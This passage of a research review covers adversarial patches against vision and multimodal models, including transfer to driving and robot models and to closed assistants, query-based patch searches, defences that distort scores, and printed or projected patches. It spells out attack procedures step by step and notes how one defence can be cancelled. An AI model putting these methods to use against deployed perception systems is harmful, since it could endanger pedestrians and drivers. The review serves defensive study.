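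On LaWAM, a model not used to make the patch, the success rate was 92.25% with the random pattern, 81.00% with Lu and colleagues' method, and 41.75% and 36.75% with the two versions of Liu and colleagues' patch. Liu and colleagues' patch may have benefited from training in the exact position where they tested it. Even so, a pattern can evidently greatly reduce the success rate of a robot model other than its surrogate without directly targeting the encoder's output.

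### Three driving models

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested patches in the driving simulator CARLA on three models that describe a road scene and recommend an action. Dolphins uses a CLIP encoder, OmniDrive uses EVA-02, and LeapVAD uses the vision-language model Qwen-VL. A patch on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and another on a billboard beside a highway was meant to make it recommend turning right into a barrier.

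They used evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from the model's outputs under random changes to the patch. The loss uses CLIP's text encoder to measure how close the model's answer is in meaning to a target sentence. They tried 40 candidate patches in each of 150 rounds, which gives the roughly 6,000 queries they report. They also describe testing every candidate under five random shifts of position and brightness, which would bring the total to about 30,000 model runs. All these queries go to the surrogate, so trying the finished patch on another model is still a transfer test.

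Their transfer rate is the ratio of victim to surrogate success described earlier. The table shows success rates, with the transfer rate in brackets.

| Scene | Patch made on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% (0.77) | 62.1% (0.82) |
| Crossing | OmniDrive | 61.7% (0.73) | 84.4% | 68.5% (0.81) |
| Crossing | LeapVAD | 65.2% (0.91) | 72.1% (1.01) | 71.7% |
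| Highway | Dolphins | 78.3% | 61.7% (0.79) | 65.4% (0.84) |
| Highway | OmniDrive | 64.2% (0.75) | 85.7% | 70.8% (0.83) |
| Highway | LeapVAD | 68.1% (0.92) | 74.3% (1.01) | 73.9% |

The two values of 1.01 follow from the formula, but the paper prints 0.85 and 0.87, which come from dividing by the success of OmniDrive's own patch instead of LeapVAD's. The error affects Fernandez and colleagues' conclusion that OmniDrive's different encoder partly isolates it from patches made on the other two models. With the corrected values, the average incoming transfer rate at the crossing is 0.89 for OmniDrive, 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD, so OmniDrive is the most exposed of the three.

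The table does not clearly support the idea that similar encoders make transfer easier. Patches transferred between LeapVAD and OmniDrive at least as well as between LeapVAD and Dolphins, even though the paper groups LeapVAD and Dolphins together as CLIP-based. No two of the models use exactly the same encoder, so the experiment could not test the effect of identical weights.

The transfer rates may also be too high. The team recorded drives without a patch but does not report how often the models recommended the unsafe action in them, and it did not test an ordinary advertisement in the same place. If a model would recommend the unsafe action in, say, 40% of frames with any poster, a fall from 76.0% to 58.3% would mean that the pattern had lost about half its effect, not a quarter. Each pairing's rate also comes from only five simulated drives per scene.

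Surprisingly, optimising a patch on all three models at once brought no visible benefit. The resulting patch succeeded on 64.3% of trials with Dolphins, 69.8% with OmniDrive and 63.5% with LeapVAD. On each model, the best patch made on a single other model did slightly better, though with so few drives the differences could be chance.

### Infrared patches and the CLIP family

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, compared encoders more directly. They adapted four members of the CLIP family to infrared images and made wearable universal patches. Each patch is a square grid of curved lines that can be cut from cold material, with sides a quarter of the person's height. An evolutionary search adjusts the curves to move the encoder's features away from those typical of people. The attacker does not see the weights or gradients but does see these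 features, which is more access than a commercial service normally gives.

A trial succeeds if the encoder no longer labels the person as a person. The table gives results for patches made with one collection of infrared images.

| Patch made on | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.33% | 14.53% | 51.15% | 13.95% |
| OpenCLIP | 36.75% | 61.67% | 11.38% | 15.56% |
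| Meta-CLIP | 9.43% | 9.94% | 34.33% | 12.34% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.60% | 5.74% | 19.53% | 48.33% |

The patches succeeded on average 60% of the time on the encoder they were made for and 21% of the time on the others. The researchers did not test a plain patch as a control, but three simpler patterns they adapted to the same task succeeded 18% to 34% of the time, so much of the 21% may come from covering the person. OpenAI CLIP and Meta-CLIP have the same architecture, yet patches transferred between them 51.15% of the time in one direction and 9.43% in the other.

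Changing the scene mattered much less than changing the encoder, at least for OpenAI CLIP. Patches made on that encoder with any one of five infrared datasets succeeded 81% to 100% of the time on the other four. When Hu and colleagues filmed people wearing a patch from 6 to 13 metres away, it succeeded in 71% of frames indoors and 74% outdoors.

They then tested language output. In four of their models, which pair OpenAI CLIP with different language models, the patch lowered caption accuracy scores by 15 to 19 points on a 100-point scale, from starting values of 63 to 69. It also lowered the share of correct answers to questions about the images by 16 to 20 points. The simpler patterns usually did much less damage, so the optimised pattern carried over to several language models through one encoder.

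The language models kept most of their accuracy, although the same kind of patch changed the encoder's label for 94% of images. One likely reason is that a classifier uses a single summary of the whole image, while a language model usually receives features for every tile, and the patch covers only some tiles. How often a patch changes an encoder's label is therefore a poor predictor of how badly the complete system will fail.

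### Closed multimodal models

*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant test of closed models. It used three public CLIP encoders as surrogates and tried to make commercial models report a stop sign in driving scenes that had none. The method designs a new patch for each photograph, choosing its position, shape and pattern, so the patches are not universal. Each covers about 1% of the image. In the digital tests, each patch changes pixel values by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit more typical of noise perturbations than of adversarial patches.

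| Model | Digital, 992 scenes | Digital, ten scenes | Printed, same ten scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B (open) | 37.2% | 5 | 3 |

Without a patch, none of the models met the criterion for success on the 992 scenes, so the successes with a patch show targeted transfer to closed systems. But two successes in only ten printed trials are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. A universal patch would probably do worse, because it could not adapt to each scene. A fully visible patch might do better, since Guo and colleagues found that success rose when they allowed larger pixel changes. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

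Attacks that add noise to the whole image reach much higher success rates. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports more than 90% success against GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, again for a chosen target. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows individual successes on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their browser interfaces.

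Those rates do not carry over to patches. When Guo and colleagues confined the first of these methods to the same 1% of the image, it succeeded against GPT-4o 29.4% of the time. The scenes and targets differed from the original test, but most of the drop probably comes from the smaller area. An attacker with a printed patch also cannot alter the rest of the camera's image.

An attacker may not need an optimised pattern. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) places written instructions in the scene and tests this attack on ten multimodal models. The attack exploits the model's ability to read, so its success does not show whether adversarial patterns transfer.

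### Compared with separately trained detectors

Large pretrained encoders have made transfer easier when the victim and surrogate models are derived from the same weights. The fall from 98.25% to 5.75% on OpenVLA-oft-w is larger than most transfer effects between detectors. Retrained detectors are a fair comparison because they share an architecture and training data but not weights. Wu and colleagues' YOLOv3 patch lost more than half its effect on a retrained YOLOv3.

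Little evidence suggests that transfer between separately trained encoders has become easier. Hu and colleagues' patches kept about a third of their success on other members of the CLIP family, and that figure includes the effect of covering the person. Cao and colleagues' detector patches kept about 84% of their effect on other detectors. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues restricted their patterns to a few curves and searched without gradients, while Cao and colleagues designed their patches to transfer. Liu and colleagues and Fernandez and colleagues report results more favourable to the attacker, but neither study isolates the encoder's contribution.

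The noise results are the best reason to expect more transfer. An attacker who can reach a chosen target on a closed model using only public CLIP encoders must be exploiting features shared by the encoders and the closed model. No one has tested on closed models whether a single visible patch can exploit those features across many scenes. A direct test would combine one language model with several encoders, some identical to the surrogate's and some trained separately, and compare the same universal patch with a grey square on each.

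## Searching for a patch by querying the victim

A query-based search avoids the main uncertainty of a transfer attack, which is whether the victim shares the surrogate's weaknesses, but it can take thousands of queries. Most of these searches also make a patch for only one image, so the attacker has to repeat the search for each new image. A universal patch takes a single search, but the attacker has to test each candidate patch on many images.

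### Random search

The simplest approach is to make random changes and keep those that help. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, use a 2016 method of this kind, the Hastings Patch Attack, as their baseline. It covers parts of one image with grey rectangles and looks for the best positions and shapes by Metropolis-Hastings sampling:

1. Place the rectangles at random and query the victim.
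2. Move or resize them at random and query again.
3. Keep the change if it helps. If it does not, keep it only occasionally, so that the search can leave a dead end.
4. When the query budget runs out, use the best arrangement found.

Patch-RS, the patch version of *Sparse-RS*, also searches for the colours of the pixels:

1. Start with a random position and random pixel values, query the victim and record the loss.
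2. Propose a random change to the position and the values.
3. Query the victim with the changed patch, and keep the change only if the loss falls.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller changes until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

For an untargeted attack, the loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the attack succeeds when the loss is negative.

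Attacks without gradients can outperform attacks that use them. When *Sparse-RS* changed 50 scattered pixels per image instead of a patch, it fooled VGG on 98.2% of images and ResNet-50 on 95.8%, compared with 87.0% and 81.2% for the best white-box attack under the same limit. Gradients are a poor guide to which pixels to change because that choice is a combinatorial problem.

Those attacks, and the 20-pixel patches that *Sparse-RS* uses for untargeted attacks, are each fitted to a single image. *Sparse-RS* also produces targeted universal patches, which achieved the 70.8% success rate on VGG quoted earlier. It finds them with the same search, except that the search has to lower the average loss over many images, and each image requires a query.

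### Reinforcement learning over position and texture

Yang and colleagues replaced random sampling with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices work. Their attack also makes its patches for one image at a time:

1. A small neural network, the agent, chooses a position in the image, one of 30 textures for the target class and the part of that texture to cut out.
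2. The attack pastes the cut-out into the image and queries the victim.
3. The agent receives a reward that rises with the victim's probability for the target class.
4. The agent adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded choices more likely.
5. If the agent stops improving before the attack succeeds, a new agent adds another patch.

The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, of which it classifies 72.8% correctly without an attack. Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks up to 50,000. Yang and colleagues found similar results in the tests they ran on DenseNet-121, ResNeXt-50 and MobileNetV2.

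| Search | Untargeted: accuracy left | Area covered | Queries | Targeted success | Area covered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings, grey | 0.4% | 18.1% | 10,000 | 23.2% | 71.5% | 50,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain colours | 0.0% | 5.4% | 9,681 | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Hastings, textures | 1.1% | 5.4% | 3,523 | 99.8% | 10.9% | 14,345 |
| Reinforcement learning, textures | 0.3% | 5.1% | 1,137 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |

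The targeted attack's high success comes from the textures, since the Hastings search did just as well once it could use them. Reinforcement learning mainly reduces the number of queries, by about 40% in the targeted attack and 68% in the untargeted one.

However, Yang and colleagues made the textures from ImageNet's training photographs using VGG19, so the attack relies partly on features that VGG19 shares with the victims and depends on a surrogate more than its query count suggests. They also made ordinary white-box patches on VGG19, one for each class, covering 9% of the image. These produced the target label 98.2% of the time on VGG19 but at most 1.7% on the four victims. Queries evidently help a great deal, but the comparison exaggerates how much, because the query-based attack could also adapt its patches to each image.

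### Searching with labels only

Many products return a label without a score. A failed candidate then gives the attacker no hint of how close it came. DevoPatch, a decision-based attack by Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, gets round this by starting with a patch that already works and shrinking it:

1. Take a photograph that the victim assigns to the wanted class.
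2. Cut a large rectangle out of it and paste it over the same part of the image under attack. Prepare ten such rectangles, all of which produce the wanted label. Four whole numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners, describe each one.
3. Make a new rectangle by adding the difference between two of the others to the smallest one, then shift each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1. If the smallest has its left edge at pixel 40 and the other two have theirs at 52 and 47, the new left edge is at 45, give or take a pixel.
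4. Query the victim. If the label is still the wanted one and the new rectangle is smaller than the largest of the ten, replace the largest with it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

The victims were a convolutional network, a transformer and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Each patch fits one image.

| Victim | Untargeted: area | Queries | Targeted: area | Queries |
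|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.0% | 1,350 | 23.8% | 1,262 |
| ViT-B/16 | 13.8% | 1,314 | 26.0% | 1,257 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 14.8% | 1,337 | 25.5% | 1,275 |

Chen and colleagues report 100% success in every case, but this is almost guaranteed because the method falls back on covering practically the whole image if the first rectangles fail. The patch's area is therefore the more meaningful result. The reported query counts are also somewhat low, because they stop when the smallest patch is found, whereas an attacker would have to search further without improvement before recognising it as the smallest.

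Score-based methods work much less well when the victim returns only labels. On ResNet-152, with patches of about the same area as DevoPatch's, Patch-RS succeeded on 55.4% of images in untargeted attacks and 0.1% in targeted ones. Yang and colleagues' textured patches still succeeded on 84.8% and 82.0%, respectively, probably because the textures already resemble the target class.

DevoPatch's patches also transfer poorly. Untargeted patches made on ResNet-152 fooled ViT-B/16 on 7.5% of images, and the best of the six pairings reached 30.5%. This is unsurprising because each patch is a piece of an ordinary photograph and the search optimises only its position and size.

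### Estimating a gradient

With scores, an attacker can also estimate the gradient by evolution strategies, the method that Fernandez and colleagues used on driving models. In the paired version, the attacker draws $n$ random directions $u_i$ and tries each one forwards and backwards:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathcal{L}(p+\sigma u_i)-\mathcal{L}(p-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

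Here $\sigma$ is the size of the change, and each direction is weighted by how much it alters the loss.

Suppose a patch has only two pixels, both with the value 0.5, and the loss is the detector's "person" score, now 0.80. The attacker uses $\sigma = 0.1$ and the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which takes four queries.

| Patch sent | Score returned |
|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.82 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.78 |
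| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.86 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.74 |

The differences within the pairs are 0.04 and 0.12. Dividing each by $2\sigma = 0.2$ gives 0.2 and 0.6, so the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.2\,(1,1) + 0.6\,(1,-1)\big] = (0.4,\,-0.2)$$

The score rises as the first pixel increases and falls as the second increases. A step of size 0.25 against the gradient changes the patch to (0.40, 0.55). If the score is linear over that distance, it falls to 0.75.

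Real patches have far more than two pixels, so random directions miss most of the gradient. For a linear loss, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately $\sqrt{n/(n+d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the patch. A colour patch 128 pixels square has 49,152 values, so 55 pairs of queries ($n = 55$) give a cosine of 0.03. If 120 numbers were enough to describe the patch, the same number of queries would give 0.56.

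### Universal detector patches from an image generator

*Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) reduces the number of values in this way. Its method, BBNP, makes universal patches that hide people. It uses BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet that turns 120 numbers into a picture. BBNP applies evolution strategies to those numbers instead of the pixels.

In each round, BBNP draws up to 110 random variations of the current numbers, generates a patch from each and pastes it onto people's clothing at a quarter the size of the bounding box. The loss multiplies each detection's objectness by its "person" probability. Other terms in the loss keep the patch smooth and make it resemble an ordinary object. After 1,000 rounds, the attacker keeps the most effective patch.

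The tests used the INRIA photographs and five detectors. The table gives average precision for the "person" class. The last row shows results for the white-box attack by Thys and colleagues.

| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Evolution strategies on pixels | 77.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 87.7 |
| Random search on generator inputs | 68.2 | 67.1 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 87.0 |
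| *Sparse-RS* | 41.6 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| BBNP | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |
| White-box | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 85.9 |

BBNP beat *Sparse-RS* by 18 to 34 points. The table shows BBNP's best result from eight settings on each detector, which gives it an advantage, but even its worst setting beat *Sparse-RS* every time. Both parts of the method matter, because neither evolution strategies on pixels nor random search on the generator's inputs performed nearly as well.

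There is no control patch, but the pixel-based evolution strategy can serve as a rough substitute, since it hardly improved on random noise in so many dimensions, and a plain random search on pixels scored almost the same. Relative to that baseline, BBNP's patterns removed 30 to 62 points. On YOLOv5s and SSD, BBNP beat only one of the two white-box attacks tested, although Lapid and colleagues write that it beat the white-box attacks on those detectors. It beat both only on DETR, where the white-box patches did about as little as the pixel search. This is probably another case of an optimiser failing on a transformer, as with the weak patches that Bayer and colleagues made on RT-DETR.

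Lapid and colleagues then tried the best patch for each detector on the other four.

| Patch found by querying | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 23.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 31.4 | 16.3 | 36.4 | 51.9 | 80.2 |
| YOLOv5s | 41.2 | 57.7 | 28.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 |
| SSD | 48.7 | 50.1 | 46.3 | 37.2 | 76.7 |
| DETR | 45.6 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 56.0 | 57.3 |

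On average, detectors scored 33 against patches made for them and 53 against patches made for other detectors. Measured from the pixel search's average of 76, patches kept about 54% of their effect on detectors that had not been queried to make them, compared with the 84% that Cao and colleagues reached with patches designed to transfer. Lapid and colleagues say that BBNP's patches transfer better than those of the other query methods. This is true of most pairings, but on Tiny-YOLOv4 the *Sparse-RS* patches made on each of the other four detectors did better than BBNP's.

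The stated budget is 110,000 queries, or 110 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds. But BBNP scores each candidate by its average loss over the training photographs, so unless it used only one photograph per candidate, the detector processed many more than 110,000 images.

### PatchBandit and its query counts

PatchBandit, from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, makes a separate patch for each image and tries to do so with few queries. Each round has three parts:

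1. Choose a cell on a grid over the image. A simple linear model predicts how well the patch would work in each cell from four features, such as the cell's overlap with an object. The attack draws the model's weights at random from their current probability distribution, so it also explores cells it is unsure about.
2. Update the pixels by evolution strategies, using the detector's confidence in the object it originally ranked highest.
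3. Enlarge the patch if several rounds have brought no progress.

An attack succeeds if that confidence falls by at least 0.25 and ends at or below 0.10. The paper gives two different sets of median query counts for the same method.

| Detector | Success | Median patch area | Queries, main table | Queries, fixed-size comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.32% | 1,079 | 49 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.92% | 177 | 8 |
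| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1% | 8.32% | 290 | 290 |

The paper uses the figure of 49 to argue that PatchBandit needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than BBNP. With 1,079, the difference is two orders. Both figures compare a patch for one image with a universal patch. PatchBandit must repeat its search for every image, so by the stated budgets BBNP needs fewer queries in total after about 100 images if 1,079 is right, or about 2,200 if 49 is.

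In the fixed-size comparison, a patch 160 pixels wide, covering 14.8% of the image, succeeded on 71.1% of YOLOv5's images after a median of six queries. Six queries are too few to optimise a pattern of that size, so many of these successes probably came from the patch covering the object. The tests do not include a grey control patch, which would settle the question. The learned placement also contributed little, since a version without the four features succeeded slightly more often on YOLOv5, at 78.9%.

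The team also printed one patch for a bottle and photographed it in four conditions. YOLOv5 mislabeled the bottle in two and misplaced the bounding box in the other two, once with 0.81 confidence in "bottle".

### Equal success on every model

Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024), in *BB-Patch*, make the strongest claim for transfer after a query-based search. They build a universal patch from estimated gradients and report that it works almost equally well on every model, whichever one they queried. The table shows ImageNet accuracy.

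| Patch made on | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.02% | 64.06% | 68.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.21% | 34.22% | 34.21% |
| VGG16 | 35.88% | 35.88% | 35.21% |
| MobileNet | 35.92% | 35.88% | 35.92% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the patch is independent of the architecture, but the figures are too uniform to accept without further checks. With the patch made on ResNet-50, three networks scored within 0.01 points of one another, although their clean accuracies differ by up to 4 points. In every other cross-model test of patches described so far, the result clearly depended on the victim.

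Kumar and colleagues report no control patch, patch size or query count. A large patch would lower every model's accuracy whatever its pattern. In the paper's comparison on held-out models, Brown and colleagues' white-box patches left an average accuracy of 34.7% and BB-Patch left 35.2%. We would not expect two such different methods to do equally well unless much of the damage came from covering the image. However, covering the image would not explain the near-identical figures within each row, so there may also be an error in the table.

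The results were not uniform on another task, recognising distracted drivers, where accuracy under BB-Patch ranged from 51.2% on ResNet-50 to 82.1% on ConvNet. The experiment does not establish that a patch found by queries transfers to any model.

### What the attacker needs from a product

Lapid and colleagues point out that many online services return confidence scores, but acknowledge that BBNP fails without them. An attacker also needs to send many images. At one query per second, 110,000 queries take 31 hours, and at a limit of 1,000 per day they take 110 days. Sending so many similar images may expose the attacker.

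The searches above also assume that the victim receives exactly the pixels the attacker chose. A car or security camera captures a patch only through its lens, so the attacker would have to print or display every candidate, and a change in light between two frames could easily hide a score difference of 0.04, as in the example. Cloud services that accept uploads come closer to the assumed conditions. A later section covers them and a project that repeated its trials in front of a camera. An attacker can also query a surrogate model instead and transfer the finished patch to the victim, as Fernandez and colleagues did.

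### Defences that distort the scores

An operator who wants to keep returning scores can make them misleading. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply the classifier's raw scores by a random number $m$, drawn afresh for each query, before converting them to probabilities. The ratio between any two probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m}$$

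Because $m$ is positive, the order of the classes and the accuracy do not change. But if two classes have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the first is reported as 67% when $m$ is 0.5 and as 94% when $m$ is 2. Random changes of this size hide the small differences that guide a search.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested noise perturbations against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with up to 10,000 queries per image. With $m$ between 0.5 and 10, the success rate of an evolution-strategies attack fell from 99.3% to 57.8%, and that of the Square attack, a random search that changes square regions, fell from 100% to 59.6%. With $m$ up to 1,000, the Square attack's success rate fell further, to 48.5%, and its successful attacks took 14 queries on average. The attacks that still worked evidently succeeded almost at once, before they needed accurate scores. The defence would do little against patches that succeed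 within a few queries, as the large ones in the PatchBandit test did.

Averaging repeated answers weakens the defence. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, sending every image ten times raised the Square attack's success from 40.5% to 55.5%, or from 36.3% to 42.5% with the wider range of $m$. A search for a universal patch already averages over many photographs, so it would cancel part of the randomness without extra queries. An attacker who sees precise enough scores for at least three classes could also remove $m$ altogether, because $m$ multiplies every raw score equally and so cancels from the ratio of two score differences.

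Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, avoid randomness, so averaging gains the attacker nothing. Let $f$ be the gap between the two highest probabilities, which the attacker tries to close, and $\tilde{f}$ the gap in the altered output. For each image, the defence looks for altered probabilities $\tilde{y}$ that solve

$$\min_{\tilde{y}}\; \langle \nabla f,\, \nabla \tilde{f} \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{y}-\tilde{y}\|_1 \le \xi$$

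where $\hat{y}$ is the true output and $\xi$ limits the distortion. The top label stays the same, but the gradient that an attacker would infer points away from the useful direction. The calculation, which the defence can only approximate, adds about 15% to the time per image.

With a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence reduced the Square attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 47.3% under random scaling. The tested attack most like a patch completely replaces a small number of pixels, and its success rate fell from 79.8% to 38.6%. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the Square attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against the defence, more than the 26.7% against AAA, an older defence that also reshapes the scores.

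The low query limit probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the one their defence exposes, and it averaged 25 to 28 degrees during an attack on CIFAR-10. An attacker can still make progress at any angle below 90 degrees, only more slowly, so a larger query budget should recover some of the lost attack success.

An attack tailored to the defence might succeed more often. Against AAA, Dashtbani and colleagues raised the Square attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4% by reversing direction whenever progress stalled. Javeri and colleagues tried two techniques against their own defence on ViT-B/16, reaching 30.1% with the same reversal and 24.0% with averaging. Both figures are below the 33.8% they report for the ordinary Square attack on that model, so neither technique seems to have been a hard test of the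 defence.

Both defences have been tested only on classifiers, against attacks that use noise or scattered pixels instead of patches. They also leave the top label unchanged, so they do not hinder label-only searches such as DevoPatch or weaken a patch already made on a surrogate.

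## Printed patches under real cameras

Printing and photographing a patch alter it, and if the attacker made it on a surrogate, switching to the victim model weakens it further. Separating these losses takes several measurements. Suppose a patch succeeds on 80% of images against the surrogate on screen, 60% against the victim on screen, and 40% against the surrogate once printed. Changing the model cuts the success rate by a quarter, and printing cuts it by half. If the two losses are independent, the printed patch should succeed against the victim on 80% × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30% of images. Most printed trials use only the surrogate, so they measure the loss from printing and photography but not from changing the model.

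### What printing and photography change

Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 units, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were 46% less saturated on average.

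Printing tends to darken a patch. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) reports an average drop in brightness of 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, and notes that cameras don't capture the finest edges in a pattern. One patch worked on screen but failed in print until the researchers added the same darkening and blur to its training. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks robot models, instead trains a small network on photographs of a printed colour board, so the optimiser works with roughly the colours the camera will record.

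Distance removes detail. If a patch is $R$ pixels and $s$ metres wide, and each camera pixel covers $g$ metres of the scene, the number of patch pixels across one camera pixel is

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Shrestha and colleagues' patch is 256 pixels and 2 metres wide, and their simulated aerial camera covers 5.6 centimetres per pixel. Each camera pixel therefore spans $\rho \approx 7.2$ patch pixels per side and averages about 51 of them. In views from almost directly overhead, the patch's success on one of its surrogates fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

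Real lighting is hard to imitate digitally. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, photographed a printed patch in one indoor scene with two webcams and compared the photographs with digital imitations. Resizing and rotating the patch had similar effects in both, although the printed patch was weaker. Overexposing the photograph stopped the printed patch from working, but brightening the digital version made no difference. Under coloured light, YOLOv3's mAP was 0.40 in a real photograph and 0.14 in the closest digital imitation a neural network found. This single example suggests that random colour changes during training do not fully prepare a patch for real light. Schack and colleagues tested each patch only on the detector it was made for, and describe the patches as not transferable.

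### How much of the effect printing removes

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), Biton, Shams and colleagues made patches for five objects: a model car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They pasted each patch into a photograph, then printed the patch on an industrial printer and photographed it on the object from half a metre away. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the object.

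| Detector | No patch | Patch on screen | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Printing the patches removed about four-fifths of their effect on YOLOv3 and three-quarters of their effect on Faster R-CNN. The remaining effect on YOLOv3 came entirely from the cup, where confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.58. For the other four objects, average confidence was practically the same with and without the printed patch. The patches were not very strong on screen either, since YOLOv3's confidence stayed at 0.70 or higher for three of the five objects.

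Biton and colleagues attribute the loss to printed colours and to noise between one photograph and the next. They found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but 78.26% also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, so the first figure exaggerates the effect of printing. The largest change in any pixel is a better guide, averaging 221 levels for printing and 75 for repeated photographs.

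### Optimising a patch through a projector

To avoid this loss, Biton and colleagues optimised patches in front of a real camera. Printing a new patch at every step would take too long, so their method, PAPLA, uses a projector:

1. Project the current patch onto the object.
2. Photograph the object and run the detector on the photograph.
3. Use an existing attack to update the patch, and repeat.

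Across four objects, YOLOv3's average confidence was 0.14 with projected patches and 0.87 with printed patches. When the researchers used a stereo camera and took the higher score from its two lenses, the averages rose to 0.44 and 0.91.

The printed and projected patches differ both in how they were trained and in how they were applied to the object. The projector also adds light to the scene, and the projected patches altered the photographs about four times as much as the printed ones did. Biton and colleagues did not project a plain square or a digitally made patch, either of which would have helped separate the effect of training from that of the light.

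Patches also had more effect at greater distances. In 81 runs with the model car, the median drop in confidence was under 1% at half a metre, 16% at one metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond that, YOLOv3 missed the car even without a patch. The main tests with the car took place at 1.5 metres, close to the limit of detection.

Biton and colleagues then tried their patches on other detectors, comparing projected patches with patches made and pasted on screen. They included no printed patches. The table shows the percentage drop in confidence, averaged over the four objects. The YOLO11 average excludes the car, which YOLO11 did not detect even without a patch.

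| Tested on | YOLOv3 patch, on screen | YOLOv3 patch, projected | Faster R-CNN patch, on screen | Faster R-CNN patch, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 26.9% | 84.9% | 30.7% | 23.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.1% | 4.6% | 30.4% | 64.1% |
| SSD | 25.0% | 6.5% | 49.6% | 75.8% |
| RetinaNet | 5.7% | 15.4% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
| YOLO11 | 45.8% | 77.1% | 59.7% | 77.8% |
| Average of held-out tests | 17.9% | 22.5% | 41.4% | 49.3% |

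Biton and colleagues report larger average gains, from 19.8% to 35.6% for the YOLOv3 patches and from 39.1% to 52.4% for the Faster R-CNN patches, but those averages include the surrogate, the detector used to optimise the patch. On held-out detectors, projection added only 5 and 8 points respectively. Optimising through a camera therefore seems to help mainly against the surrogate. The high figures for YOLO11 may also overstate transfer, because a detector that misses the unpatched car may have been close to missing the other objects too.

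In the outdoor trial, a demonstration with two objects and a video, YOLOv4's confidence fell from 0.95 to zero for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign. The method needs a stationary object with a suitable surface, so it would not work on a moving pedestrian.

### Changing the camera

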